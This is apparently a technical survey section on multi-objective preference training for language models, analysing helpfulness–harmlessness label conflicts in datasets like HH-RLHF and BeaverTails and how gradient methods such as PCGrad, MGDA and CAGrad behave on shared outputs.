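HH-RLHF comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Crowdworkers either asked a model for help and picked the more helpful of two responses, or tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful one. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) reports a total of about 160,000 samples. Each pair was labelled for either helpfulness or harmfulness, not both, so the human labels contain no reversed pairs, and the dataset's structure resembles the first case.

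That separation disappears when researchers replace the labels with reward models. For instance, in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) train on HH-RLHF with rewards that score every completed response on all the objectives. The helpfulness reward then also applies to harmful prompts, where it has to extrapolate. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) uses the dataset to study this problem because each type of prompt in it is always labeled by its own criterion.

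For BeaverTails, crowdworkers ranked several responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The prompts came from earlier red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and the responses came from Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) uses BeaverTails for its safety trial. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) also collected both judgements on the same pairs of responses, which humans and AI annotated jointly.

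*Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the labels disagree on 53.83% of pairs in BeaverTails. In HelpSteer, which rates qualities such as correctness and verbosity, they disagree on 11.86% of pairs with three objectives and 17.94% with five. Some of this rise is expected with more objectives, since a pair counts if any two of them disagree.

The helpfulness and harmlessness labels reverse 53.83% of the pairs in BeaverTails. Unrelated labels would reverse half, so the two criteria are nearly unrelated in this dataset and slightly opposed. Labelling noise pulls the share towards one half, however. Crowdworkers agreed with each other on only 62.39% of the helpfulness preferences and 60.91% of the harmlessness preferences. If they made independent errors at the same rate on every pair, about a quarter of the labels would be wrong, and about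 38% of pairs would be reversed even if the true preferences always agreed. Asking for one combined judgement doesn't remove the disagreement between annotators. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports 61.65% agreement on combined judgements, compared with 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when annotators judged them separately.

A reversed pair doesn't show that the prompt has an output-level conflict, because a third response may beat both members of the pair on both objectives. The starvation diet and the refusal in the second case form a reversed pair, even though that case has no lasting trade-off. *VC-Soup* (2026) plots the reward differences in helpfulness and harmlessness data and finds that a substantial fraction of the samples gain on one value and lose on the other. It concludes that the values fundamentally disagree, but weak responses could produce the same plot. A pair that isn't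 reversed doesn't rule out a conflict either, because one of its responses may beat the other on both objectives even when no possible response is best on both.

The DPO losses can conflict even when the rewards behind them do not. On every reversed pair, the two losses depend on the same margin m with opposite signs, so they conflict at the output level even if a third response would satisfy the people who supplied the labels. Li and colleagues describe the two losses as negatives of each other, which isn't quite right, because their sum has a minimum at m = 0, where the model ranks the pair as the reference model does.

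To test how much reversed pairs matter, Li and colleagues also drew training sets of equal size in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs were reversed. As the share rose, results got worse on both BeaverTails and HelpSteer. One of their two training methods, DPO soups, trains a separate model for each objective and then averages the models' weights. At 90%, the averaged models came close to the model before alignment. DPO soups never combines the gradients of two objectives, so gradient conflict during training can't explain the decline. More likely, the separate models learned nearly opposite preferences, and averaging their weights cancelled these out. Having few reversed pairs also had a drawback, because changing the objectives' weights then had less effect on the models' behaviour.

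Training on data that labels each pair of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness can improve both at once. Ji, Hong and colleagues trained three Alpaca models on one such dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, with a method that treats safety as a constraint. The trained models beat the originals on helpfulness in 87.3% to 87.8% of comparisons and on harmlessness in 86.5% to 94.0%. The original models were evidently far from the Pareto front, where improving one objective would have meant worsening the other.

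### Conflicts between different prompts

Interference of the first kind can occur whenever one model learns from several sources of text. *PiKE* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tests for it in pretraining, using a 1-billion-parameter model trained on six languages and a 750-million-parameter model trained on English text from six domains. In both runs, the cosine between the sources' gradients started high and then fell. It seldom dropped below −0.1 between languages and stayed mostly positive between domains. PCGrad performed about as well as mixing the sources in each batch, because the gradients rarely conflicted.

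Li and colleagues then built a method that adjusts the share of each source according to the size and noise of its gradient. With English and Hindi, it raised average accuracy on later tasks by 7.1% and reached the baseline's accuracy 1.9 times as fast. For a 1-billion-parameter model, choosing the mixture mattered more than resolving conflicts. The result provides little evidence about the third case, because Hindi and English texts rarely give the model the same context with different continuations, so they seldom conflict over the same output distribution.

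Fine-tuning an aligned model on a customer's data can produce much stronger opposition. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, studied datasets in which a user mixes harmful questions and answers into an ordinary task, such as classifying the sentiment of film reviews. The service provider has a small set of harmful prompts with safe responses, which gives a second gradient. When the two gradients conflict, SafeGrad applies PCGrad's projection to the user's gradient only. It then adds the whole safety gradient g_align, with a weight ρ, to the projected gradient g′:

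d = g′ + ρ g_align

In a conflict, g_align·d equals ρ‖g_align‖², so to first order the user's data can't slow progress on safety. Yi and colleagues use the KL divergence from the original model on the provider's prompts as the safety loss.

The cosine between the gradients was 0.02 with no harmful examples in the data, −0.05 when a quarter of the examples were harmful, and −0.16 when all of them were. The next table gives results for Gemma-3-4B, with 1,000 user examples and 100 safety examples. The harmful score is the percentage of responses to harmful prompts that a safety classifier flags.

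| Method | Harmful score, 5% harmful data | Harmful score, 25% harmful data | Task accuracy, 25% harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.9 | 53.8 | 94.04% |
| SafeInstr: safety examples mixed into the data | 3.1 | 37.5 | 94.27% |
| PTST: safety prompt added only at use | 3.7 | 19.7 | 93.46% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3 | 4.2 | 93.92% |

SafeGrad preserves safety with almost no loss of task accuracy, but it does so by giving safety priority. On a harmful prompt, the user's loss favours a harmful answer and the safety loss favours a safe one, so no response satisfies both. Accuracy is measured only on the benign task, so it doesn't fall when the model fails to learn the harmful behaviour. Giving safety priority suits a provider defending against malicious data, but it doesn't resolve a trade-off between two objectives that the developer wants to improve.

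It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from the projection. With 20% harmful data, the harmful score was 4.4 with the KL loss and 11.7 when Yi and colleagues trained on the safe responses directly. With only 10 safety examples, the scores were 4.6 and 31.5. The main comparison doesn't include a run that adds the KL loss to the user's loss without projection. At a cosine of −0.05, the projection removes a component only 5% as long as the user's gradient. With ρ = 1, a plain sum would worsen safety only if the user's gradient were more than 20 times as long as the safety gradient. It can be that much longer early in training, because the KL loss starts at its minimum, where its gradient is zero.

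*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) also finds that safety and task gradients conflict during fine-tuning. It reports that the safety gradients lie in a few directions, which can be found from a single example, while the task gradients spread over many.

*CONGRAD* (Li, Vu et al., 2026) uses gradient conflict to select data instead of changing the update. The model learns preferences in ten languages, with a separate set of 100 prompts for each. In every round, the model writes four responses to each prompt and scores them itself, and the best and worst become a DPO pair. ConGrad keeps a running average of each language's gradient and uses PCGrad to combine the averages into a consensus direction. It then trains on the half of each language's pairs whose gradients have the highest cosine similarity with that direction. Because the prompts differ between languages,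 a model that could choose its response to each prompt independently could satisfy all the pairs.

GPT-4o compared the trained models' answers with those of the original models. The percentages are average win rates in the round where ConGrad did best.

| Training pairs | Llama3-8B, round 5 | Gemma2-2B, round 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate training for each language | 66.08% | 39.09% |
| All pairs, trained together | 66.52% | 57.51% |
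| Random selection | 66.32% | 54.25% |
| Largest gap in the model's own scores | 70.64% | 67.72% |
| Highest agreement with the consensus (ConGrad) | 73.22% | 69.22% |
| Lowest agreement with the consensus | 64.25% | 54.35% |

Selecting pairs by gradient agreement clearly beats selecting them at random. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to less interference between languages, but the other rows make that uncertain. Training the languages together did no worse than training them separately on Llama, and much better on Gemma, so sharing a model caused no net harm. Choosing pairs with a large score gap, which ignores gradients, brought most of the improvement and was slightly ahead of ConGrad on Llama in rounds 3 and 4. Pairs that agree with the consensus may simply have cleaner labels. Some pairs that ConGrad rejected were valid but specific to one language, such as English puns and a description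 of a Chinese family dinner.

### Why a measured cosine can mislead

These studies all use cosines to detect conflict, but the cosine between two batch gradients can be close to zero even when the objectives disagree strongly on individual prompts. Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) show in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* that the objectives' DPO gradients on a single pair of responses differ only by a scalar factor, so their cosine is 1 if the labels agree and −1 if they don't.

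Averaging over a batch hides these extremes. At the start of training, every pair has the same factor σ(−βm) = ½. If the pairs' gradient directions are also equally long and perpendicular to each other, and a share ρ of the pairs is reversed, the cosine between the batch gradients is

cos φ = (1 − ρ) − ρ = 1 − 2ρ.

If half of the pairs are reversed, the overall cosine is zero, even though each pair has a cosine of 1 or −1. BeaverTails, with 53.83% of pairs reversed, would have an overall cosine of −0.08. If 10% are reversed, the overall cosine is 0.8, so a method that acts only on negative cosines would do nothing about the reversed pairs. Real gradients from different prompts overlap, so the actual cosine also depends on how training on one prompt affects the others.

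Sampling noise has a separate effect. Each batch gradient is the true gradient plus an error that depends on which examples are in the batch. In a space with d dimensions, two independent random directions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d in size, or 0.001 for a million dimensions. If the two objectives use separate batches, their errors therefore add a lot of length to the gradients but almost nothing to the inner product. Let sᵢ be the squared length of the error in gradient i divided by the squared length of the true gradient. The measured cosine is then roughly

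cos φ / √((1 + s₁)(1 + s₂)).

If the errors are three times as long as the true gradients, s₁ and s₂ are both 9, and a true cosine of −0.8 is measured as −0.08. Batches four times as large would reduce both to 2.25 and bring the measured value to about −0.25. The measured cosine usually has the correct sign if d is large enough, but its size depends as much on the batch as on the objectives. Yi and colleagues trained with batches of 10, so noise may partly explain why their cosines stayed small even on entirely harmful data. In pretraining, the same effect would make a real conflict appear milder in both PCGrad's calculations and the researchers' measurements.

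The errors in the two gradient estimates aren't independent when both objectives score the same responses, as two reward models do in RLHF. For one sampled response y, the estimated gradients are A₁(y)∇log π(y) and A₂(y)∇log π(y), where A₁ and A₂ are its advantages under the two rewards. They lie on the same line, so their cosine is 1 or −1. In a small batch, a few responses can therefore move the measured cosine far from zero in either direction, even if the true gradients are nearly perpendicular.

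## What do PCGrad, MGDA and CAGrad do to gradients from a shared output?

With two objectives, PCGrad, MGDA and CAGrad all produce an update of the form

d = a₁g₁ + a₂g₂,

where neither weight is ever negative. Collecting the terms in each update rule gives the weights.

| Rule | Weight a₁ | Weight a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 | 1 |
| PCGrad, when the gradients conflict | 1 − g₁·g₂/‖g₁‖² | 1 − g₁·g₂/‖g₂‖² |
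| MGDA | α | 1 − α |
| CAGrad | ½ + λw | ½ + λ(1 − w) |

In the last row, w is the weight that CAGrad's inner optimisation gives to objective 1, and λ = c‖g₀‖/‖g_w‖. The PCGrad weights come from *ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which uses the projection in reinforcement learning on helpfulness and safety. When the gradients conflict, g₁·g₂ is negative, so both PCGrad weights are above 1 and the shorter gradient gets the larger weight.

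*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022) also shows that, for any number of tasks, PCGrad is equivalent to rescaling the losses at every step. With three or more objectives, the scaling depends on the random order of the projections. *Jacobian Descent for Multi-Objective Optimization* (2024) gives an example in which PCGrad's update conflicts with one of the objectives, even when averaged over the possible orders.

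### The weights act on the rewards

In reinforcement learning without clipping, gᵢ is the average of Aᵢ(y)∇log π(y | x) over the sampled responses, where Aᵢ(y) is the advantage of response y under reward i. If both gradients use the same samples, then

a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ = average of [a₁A₁(y) + a₂A₂(y)] ∇log π(y | x).

The bracket is the advantage of y under the single reward a₁r₁ + a₂r₂. A PCGrad, MGDA or CAGrad step is therefore an ordinary policy-gradient step on a weighted reward whose weights change during training. The separate gradients are used only to choose the weights, and the training code needs only ‖g₁‖², ‖g₂‖² and g₁·g₂ from them. Fang and colleagues write their own method in this form, recomputing the weights for every minibatch and holding them fixed while differentiating.

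The identity can fail when clipping removes the gradient for one objective but not another. PPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) sample a batch of responses and then make several updates with it. Once a token's probability has risen past a limit since sampling, clipping removes its gradient if its advantage is positive but keeps it if the advantage is negative. Suppose the probability is now 1.5 times its original value, the limit is 1.28 times, and the advantages are 1 for helpfulness and −1.5 for safety. Clipping the objectives separately removes the helpfulness term and leaves −1.5. Adding the advantages before clipping leaves −0.5, so clipping separately makes the gradient that lowers the token's probability three times as large. The identity is exact on the first update after sampling, because no probability has changed yet. In DPO, the weights multiply the losses instead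 of the rewards.

### Which weights improve both objectives

For conflicting gradients, let k = −cos φ, which lies between 0 and 1, and let R compare how much each gradient contributes to the update:

R = a₂‖g₂‖ / (a₁‖g₁‖).

Objective 1 improves to first order if a₁‖g₁‖² + a₂g₁·g₂ is positive, which means R < 1/k. Objective 2 improves if R > k. When the gradients are 120 degrees apart, k is 0.5, so any R between 0.5 and 2 improves both objectives. The range shrinks towards 1 as the angle approaches 180 degrees, and it is empty at 180 degrees.

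Substituting the weights from the table above, with t = ‖g₂‖/‖g₁‖, gives the next table. The formulas are calculated directly from the update rules and are not theorems from the papers that introduced those rules.

| Rule | R | Example: 120 degrees, g₂ four times as long |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | t | 4 |
| PCGrad | (t + k)/(1 + kt) | 1.5 |
| Sum of unit-length gradients | 1 | 1 |
| MGDA | (1 + kt)/(t + k) | 0.67 |

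In the example, the plain sum makes objective 1 worse because the sum's R is 4, outside the range from 0.5 to 2. The other rules, except CAGrad, always stay inside the range. PCGrad favours the longer gradient and MGDA favours the shorter one, by the same factor. CAGrad equals the plain sum at c = 0 and moves towards MGDA as c grows, so with a small c it can still fall outside the range.

PCGrad keeps the weaker objective from getting worse, but it doesn't give the two objectives equal gains. Its first-order gain for objective i is ‖gᵢ‖² sin²φ, so an objective whose gradient is ten times as long gains a hundred times as much. *Tackling Failure Modes of PINNs and PIKANs Using Conflict-Free Gradients* (2026), which studies networks trained on physical equations, proves that the gain is quadratic in gradient length. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) shows that the two projected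 gradients keep the length ratio of the originals. In its setting, a language model learns from a reward and from a teacher model, and the reward's gradient can be 3,400 times as long as the teacher's, so the teacher's projected gradient makes up about 0.03% of the combined length.

Norm-PCGrad, a variant of PCGrad, rescales both projected gradients to length 1 before adding them. *Tackling Failure Modes* proves that for two losses it gives the same direction as ConFIG, another conflict-free method. When the two objectives conflict, dividing each original gradient by its length and adding the results also gives this direction. Each projected gradient is perpendicular to the other objective's original gradient, so the sum of the rescaled projections bisects the angle between g₁ and g₂, as does the sum of the unit-length gradients.

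### Gradients of equal length

If ‖g₁‖ = ‖g₂‖, then t = 1 and R = 1 for every rule in the table, whatever the angle between the gradients. In this case, all the methods keep the direction of the plain sum and change only the length of the step.

- PCGrad gives (1 − cos φ)(g₁ + g₂) in a conflict. The factor is just above 1 when the angle is just over 90 degrees, and close to 2 when the gradients are nearly opposite.
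- MGDA gives ½(g₁ + g₂), because its formula for α reduces to ½.
- CAGrad gives ½(1 + c)(g₁ + g₂). Both gradients have the same inner product with their average, so only ‖g_w‖ is left for CAGrad to minimise, and equal weights do that.

With two objectives, MGDA therefore always assigns equal weights if both gradients are first rescaled to length 1, so the only remaining effect comes from the rescaling.

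The change in step length may not matter either. Adam divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes, so a constant factor such as MGDA's ½ cancels almost completely. PCGrad's factor changes with the angle between the gradients, so Adam removes only part of it.

The factor does matter if training adds the gradient of the KL penalty afterwards. Multiplying the reward gradients by 1.97 without scaling the penalty shifts the balance between them as much as dividing β by 1.97. PCGrad then lets the model move further from its reference whenever the objectives conflict strongly. Comparing PCGrad with a plain sum at the same β would partly measure the effect of this relatively weaker penalty.

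How close training comes to equal lengths depends on how the developer scales the rewards. The inner-product calculation has a counterpart for rewards in a result by Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*. They analyse an idealised training step of size η, which multiplies the probability of each response by exp(ηs) and renormalises, where s is the response's score. To first order, the average of reward rᵢ then changes by η times the covariance of rᵢ and s, averaged over prompts. For the weighted score s = a₁r₁ + a₂r₂,

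Cov(r₁, s) = a₁Var(r₁) + a₂Cov(r₁, r₂).

This has the same form as g₁·d, with the standard deviation of a reward in place of the gradient's length and the correlation between the rewards in place of the cosine. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation on a prompt makes the two standard deviations equal. The plain sum of the rescaled rewards then has R = 1, so on that prompt it can't make either objective worse to first order.

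Some reinforcement learning methods already do something close to this. GDPO, as Lu and Jiang describe it, normalises the advantages of each reward separately and then adds them. It doesn't need a separate gradient for each reward, and it leaves little imbalance for PCGrad or MGDA to correct. The match is inexact because ordinary gradient descent on a network's parameters differs from the idealised step. Clipping adds another difference, though Lu and Jiang prove that an objective still improves if clipping removes a small enough part of the gradient.

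### A reversed pair in DPO

Suppose helpfulness prefers response A to response B, and safety prefers B to A. Let m be the log-ratio margin of A over B. The helpfulness loss is −log σ(βm) and the safety loss is −log σ(−βm), so the improvement directions are

g₁ = βσ(−βm)∇m and g₂ = −βσ(βm)∇m.

They point in opposite directions for any architecture, and their lengths are equal only at m = 0.

| Rule | Update | Where it stops |
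|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, w₁ + w₂ = 1 | β[w₁ − σ(βm)]∇m | σ(βm) = w₁ |
| PCGrad | 0 | Wherever it starts |
| MGDA | 0 | Wherever it starts |
| CAGrad | (1 − c)β[½ − σ(βm)]∇m | m = 0 |

Training on the weighted sum converges to a specific margin m. In DPO, σ(βm) is the probability with which the model's implied reward predicts that A beats B. With w₁ = 0.8, training settles where this probability is 0.8, as if 80% of annotators had preferred A and 20% had preferred B. With β = 0.1, the margin is about 13.9. Li and colleagues, who measured the share of reversed pairs in BeaverTails, argue that opposed losses keep a weighted sum from aligning the model with either objective. On one such pair, neither objective is fully met, but training still reaches the compromise that the developer chose.

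PCGrad and MGDA produce a zero update here, as they do whenever two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. MGDA's mixture has length zero at α = σ(βm), and PCGrad's weights, 1/σ(−βm) and 1/σ(βm), are in the same ratio as MGDA's. Both methods therefore weight the losses so that the current margin is already optimal. Multiplying the losses by 0.8 and 0.2 beforehand still gives a zero update, because the gradients still point in opposite directions.

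The average gradient g₀ favours one objective and harms the other, so CAGrad takes the shortest step along g₀ that its ball allows, which is (1 − c)g₀. This update has the same direction as the plain average, and with c below 1 it reaches the same place more slowly.

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* introduces a version of CAGrad for DPO that uses the developer's weights in g₀ and caps each correction weight at the weight of its objective. On a reversed pair, this version moves toward σ(βm) = w₁ at 1 − c times the normal speed, which is 60% for c = 0.4, the value used for two of the paper's models. The cap has no effect here because CAGrad puts its whole correction weight on one gradient. The cap therefore changes only the length of the correction, which the algorithm normalises in its next step. The paper's lemma has the same conclusion, but its proof relies on the claim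 that all mixtures of collinear gradients have the same direction, which is false for opposite gradients.

Yu and colleagues defended PCGrad by arguing that random batches make a cosine of exactly −1 unlikely. That argument suits tasks with separate data. On a reversed pair, both gradients come from the same two responses, so they lie on a common line no matter which pair is sampled. At the start of training, a batch of only reversed pairs also gives exactly opposite gradients, because every pair has the same factor of ½. Later the factors vary from pair to pair, and the batch gradients are no longer quite opposite.

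### Three responses to one prompt

In reinforcement learning, the model can also find a response that neither objective penalizes. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses: a full answer, a refusal, and a safe answer that is still useful. The next table gives their rewards and the gradients at their logits. Each gradient is the response's probability times its advantage.

| Response | Probability | Helpfulness | Safety | u₁ | u₂ | Plain sum | PCGrad |
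|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.45 | 1 | 0 | 0.2115 | −0.2430 | −0.0315 | −0.0603 |
| Refusal | 0.45 | 0 | 1 | −0.2385 | 0.2070 | −0.0315 | −0.0639 |
| Safe, useful answer | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.0270 | 0.0360 | 0.0630 | 0.1241 |

The cosine between u₁ and u₂ is −0.97, an angle of about 166 degrees. The plain sum still moves the model towards the response that serves both objectives, as in the earlier example with the careful answer.

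If the model can adjust each logit separately, PCGrad's update is about twice as long as the plain sum and points within about one degree of it. For this step, PCGrad trains on 1.98 times helpfulness plus 1.97 times safety. MGDA gives about half the plain sum, (−0.015, −0.016, 0.031), and CAGrad with c = 0.5 gives about three quarters of it, (−0.023, −0.024, 0.047). Both also point within about one degree of the plain sum. The two gradients have lengths of 0.320 and 0.321, so this is nearly the equal-length case. Although the gradients conflict severely by the usual measure, the methods change almost nothing except the step size.

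If the model can't give the safe, useful answer and gives each of the other two half of the time, the gradients become (0.25, −0.25) and (−0.25, 0.25). Their equal-weight sum is zero, and so are the updates of PCGrad, MGDA and CAGrad. Unequal weights would make one response more likely and lower the objective that prefers the other. Lu and Jiang analyse a similar case, in which a model puts nearly all its probability on two kinds of response. Each idealised step changes the log-odds by η times the difference in weighted score, so the response with the higher weighted score gains probability, and an objective that prefers the other one declines at every step. A method that keeps changing the weights can change which response gains probability, but it can't improve both objectives.

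A very rare third response helps little more than having none. If its probability is ε and the other two share the rest equally, the plain sum raises its logit by 0.7ε(1 − ε) per unit of step size. This is 0.063 at ε = 0.1, as in the table, but 0.0007 at ε = 0.001, 90 times smaller. At ε = 0.001 the cosine between the two gradients is −0.999997, so PCGrad doubles the update, but only to 0.0014.

Even a small error in the weights would have a larger effect than this signal. If a₁ exceeds a₂ by 1%, the update moves the logits of the full answer and the refusal by about 0.0025 in opposite directions, more than three times the pull towards the safe, useful answer.

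When training follows the plain sum of the gradients in very small steps, the rare third response takes about 76 times as long to reach a probability of one half from 0.1% as from 10%. PCGrad can at most halve the time, and doubling the learning rate can do the same. Lu and Jiang's idealised step would do much better because it multiplies the response's odds by a fixed factor at each step, however rare the response is. Starting from 0.1% would then take only about three times as long as starting from 10%.

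But the model can learn only from responses it actually produces. Suppose it samples four responses per prompt, as Fang and colleagues do for helpfulness and safety. If the safe, useful answer has a probability of 10%, it appears in about 34% of these groups. At 0.1%, it appears in 0.4%. All the other groups contain only full answers and refusals, which each score 1 in total under equal weights. Their combined advantages are therefore zero, and no choice of weights can push the model towards a response it didn't sample. Lu and Jiang's convergence analysis also suggests that training on a weighted score can stall near a poor solution when the model gives the best response little probability.

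### Where changing the weights can help

The example is nearly ideal for the plain sum because the rewards have the same scale. If the developer's safety model gives scores twice as large and nobody corrects for it, the plain sum becomes (−0.27, 0.18, 0.10), which raises the refusal more than the safe, useful answer and lowers expected helpfulness. PCGrad gives (−0.10, −0.09, 0.19). Its weights on the original scales are 2.95 for helpfulness and 2.97 for safety, so it almost exactly cancels the doubling. MGDA does too, with weights of 0.67 and 0.66.

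This is the main benefit the methods can offer on a shared output. When the gradients are almost opposite, only a narrow range of weights improves both objectives, from R = 0.97 to R = 1.03 in this example. Weights picked by hand would probably miss that range, and the best weights may change during training. The methods compute suitable weights at each step. In this case, halving the safety reward would have worked as well, without computing separate gradients. And if the developer had doubled the safety reward on purpose, PCGrad and MGDA would have overridden that choice.

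Steep curvature is another of the conditions in the "tragic triad" that motivated PCGrad. In Liu and colleagues' two-parameter example, ordinary gradient descent keeps jumping between the walls of a narrow valley, and weighting the gradients differently can restore progress along its floor. PCGrad can't do this when the gradients have equal length, because it keeps the direction of the plain sum and takes a longer step, which makes overshooting more likely. This limit also appears in Yu and colleagues' theorem on when a PCGrad step beats a plain one, which for equal lengths requires a cosine of −1, where both updates are zero.

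Objectives that share an output can still have steep curvature, but the DPO loss contributes little of it. For one pair, the second derivative of the loss with respect to the margin is at most β²/4, or 0.0025 when β is 0.1. Steep curvature would have to come mainly from how fast the margins change with the network's parameters.

The remaining case concerns DPO batches that mix pairs on which the objectives agree with reversed pairs. At the start of training every pair has the same factor. Let p be the sum of ∇m over the agreeing pairs, in the direction that both objectives favour. Let q be the sum over the reversed pairs, in the direction that objective 1 favours. Up to a common factor,

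g₁ = p + q and g₂ = p − q.

The reversed pairs cancel in the plain sum, which is 2p, so the update follows the pairs on which the objectives agree. If p and q are perpendicular, g₁ and g₂ are equally long, and PCGrad, MGDA and CAGrad also follow p. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* trains on 92,858 pairs of summaries with quality and brevity as objectives, and 60% of these pairs are reversed. If the pairs' gradients were perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between g₁ and g₂ would be −0.2, and PCGrad's update would be 20% longer than the plain sum.

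With unequal weights, PCGrad also changes the direction of the update. For weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the weighted sum is p + 0.6q. Applying PCGrad to the weighted gradients gives 1.2p + 0.48q, which reduces the ratio of q's coefficient to p's from 0.6 to 0.4. The update therefore depends more on the pairs where the objectives agree and less on the developer's decision about the rest.

The methods are most useful when p and q overlap. Suppose both objectives prefer the longer response in most agreeing pairs, while the reversed pairs contain a long, helpful response and a short, safe one. Learning from the agreeing pairs then makes the model favour long responses, which also pushes it towards the helpful response in the reversed pairs. For example, let p = (1, 0) and q = (2, 1), so that g₁ = p + q = (3, 1) and g₂ = p − q = (−1, −1).

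| Rule | Update | Gain for objective 1 | Gain for objective 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (2, 0) | 6 | −2 |
| PCGrad | (1.2, −1.6) | 2 | 0.4 |
| MGDA | (0.2, −0.4) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| CAGrad, c = 0.5 | (0.65, −0.35) | 1.59 | −0.29 |

The plain sum includes what the two objectives agree on but still makes objective 2 worse. MGDA's update is p minus p's component along q, so the model learns from the agreeing pairs only what leaves the overall balance on the reversed pairs unchanged. MGDA and PCGrad both improve both objectives, while CAGrad reduces the harm to objective 2 but doesn't remove it.

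This interference comes from the shared weights, since a model that could treat each prompt separately would learn the agreeing pairs without disturbing the others. It is therefore the kind of parameter-level conflict the methods were built for, even though the objectives share an output. The plain sum would also correct part of the damage later. Once the margins of the reversed pairs move away from zero, their contributions no longer cancel, and each pair pulls its margin back toward zero with strength β[1 − 2σ(βm)].

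## Can these methods reach models that a weighted sum cannot?

One argument for gradient-manipulation methods is that a weighted sum cannot reach some Pareto optimal models, whatever its weights. Suppose three models score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two objectives. None dominates another, so all three are Pareto optimal. With weights w and 1 − w, their totals are w, 1 − w and 0.4. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so the balanced model never has the highest total. It lies in a dent, or non-convex region, of the Pareto front.

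*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) makes this argument for language models and states that fixed weights "provably" miss such regions. MGDA can stop at any Pareto optimal model, including one in a dent. Another, more practical argument is that developers rarely know good weights in advance, and training a model for every candidate setting is expensive.

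A dent alone doesn't require separate gradients, however. Tchebycheff scalarization is a fixed objective that minimizes the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal score. With an ideal score of (1, 1) and equal weights, the largest unweighted shortfall is 1 for each specialised model and 0.6 for the balanced one, so this objective picks the balanced model. *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) uses it alongside weighted sums to train language models.

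### A linear network with a dented front

Hu and colleagues studied a linear network in which k tasks share a layer of width q. The tasks trade off against each other only if q is smaller than k. They asked whether a weighted sum can reach the whole Pareto front in that case, and analysed the two extremes, q = 1 and q = k − 1.

Let ŷᵢ be the best linear predictions for task i on the training inputs. With q = 1, the tasks share a single feature, and each head can only rescale it. If s is the unit vector in the feature's direction, the feature captures (ŷᵢ·s)² of the squared length of ŷᵢ. The possible combinations of these amounts across the k tasks form 2ᵏ⁻¹ curved surfaces. A Pareto optimal point where surfaces meet can lie in a non-convex part of the Pareto front that no choice of weights reaches.

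The weighted sum reaches the whole front if flipping the signs of some of the vectors ŷᵢ can make all their pairwise inner products nonnegative. Hu and colleagues prove that this condition is also necessary, under mild assumptions about the shape of the front. A similar condition, on the inverse of the matrix of inner products, covers q = k − 1. With two tasks, flipping one sign is always enough, so the weighted sum reaches this network's whole front. With three tasks, each flip changes the sign of two of the three inner products, so if all three start out negative, at least one stays negative. For predictors drawn at random from a symmetric distribution, the probability that the condition holds for q = 1 falls as 2^(−O(k²)).

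For example, suppose three vectors ŷᵢ have length 1 and every pair has an inner product of −0.2. One shared feature can capture 0.36 of each task, and this balanced solution is Pareto optimal. Another feature can capture 0.6 of each of two tasks and none of the third. There are three such features, one for each task left out, and on average they capture 0.4 of every task. For any weights that sum to 1, at least one of these three features has a weighted total of 0.4 or more, which is higher than the balanced solution's 0.36.

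Hu and colleagues found the same pattern in SARCOS, a dataset for predicting the torques of robot arms. They chose three arms that violate the condition and trained networks with one hidden unit. Weighted sums with 100,000 random sets of weights mostly produced networks that were good at only one or two tasks. MGDA, run on the full dataset until it converged, found balanced solutions in the middle of the front.

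This is an advantage over a weighted sum, but the model is very small. Hu and colleagues leave open what happens at intermediate widths and in nonlinear networks, and they don't endorse MGDA or any other particular method.

They also propose another remedy, choosing between networks at random. In the example with three tasks, picking one of the three specialised features at random captures 0.4 of every task on average, more than the balanced feature does. Random choice makes every weighted average of the networks' losses achievable, so the new front has no dents and a weighted sum can reach every point on it.

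### Comparisons with tuned weighted sums

Two studies from 2022 tested whether the methods beat a weighted sum in ordinary multi-task networks. In one, *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues added the losses with equal weights and used standard regularisation to limit overfitting. They compared this baseline with MGDA, PCGrad and three other types of multi-task method on overlapping digits, CelebA, Cityscapes and Meta-World. No method consistently beat the baseline.

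This contradicts the large gains that Yu and colleagues reported for PCGrad on Meta-World. Kurin and colleagues attribute much of the earlier gap to a weak baseline that did not normalise the rewards. When they normalised the rewards, stored more past experience for training and regularised the policy network, the plain sum matched PCGrad on 10 tasks, and PCGrad's slight lead on 50 tasks was not significant. A run on 50 tasks took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with PCGrad or MGDA. On CelebA, PCGrad was about 35 times slower.

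They attribute the earlier gains to the methods limiting overfitting. MGDA and PCGrad can stop where the gradient of the summed loss is not zero, which resembles stopping training early. In a CelebA test without other regularisation, the methods delayed overfitting, but training on the plain sum of the losses and stopping early worked about as well.

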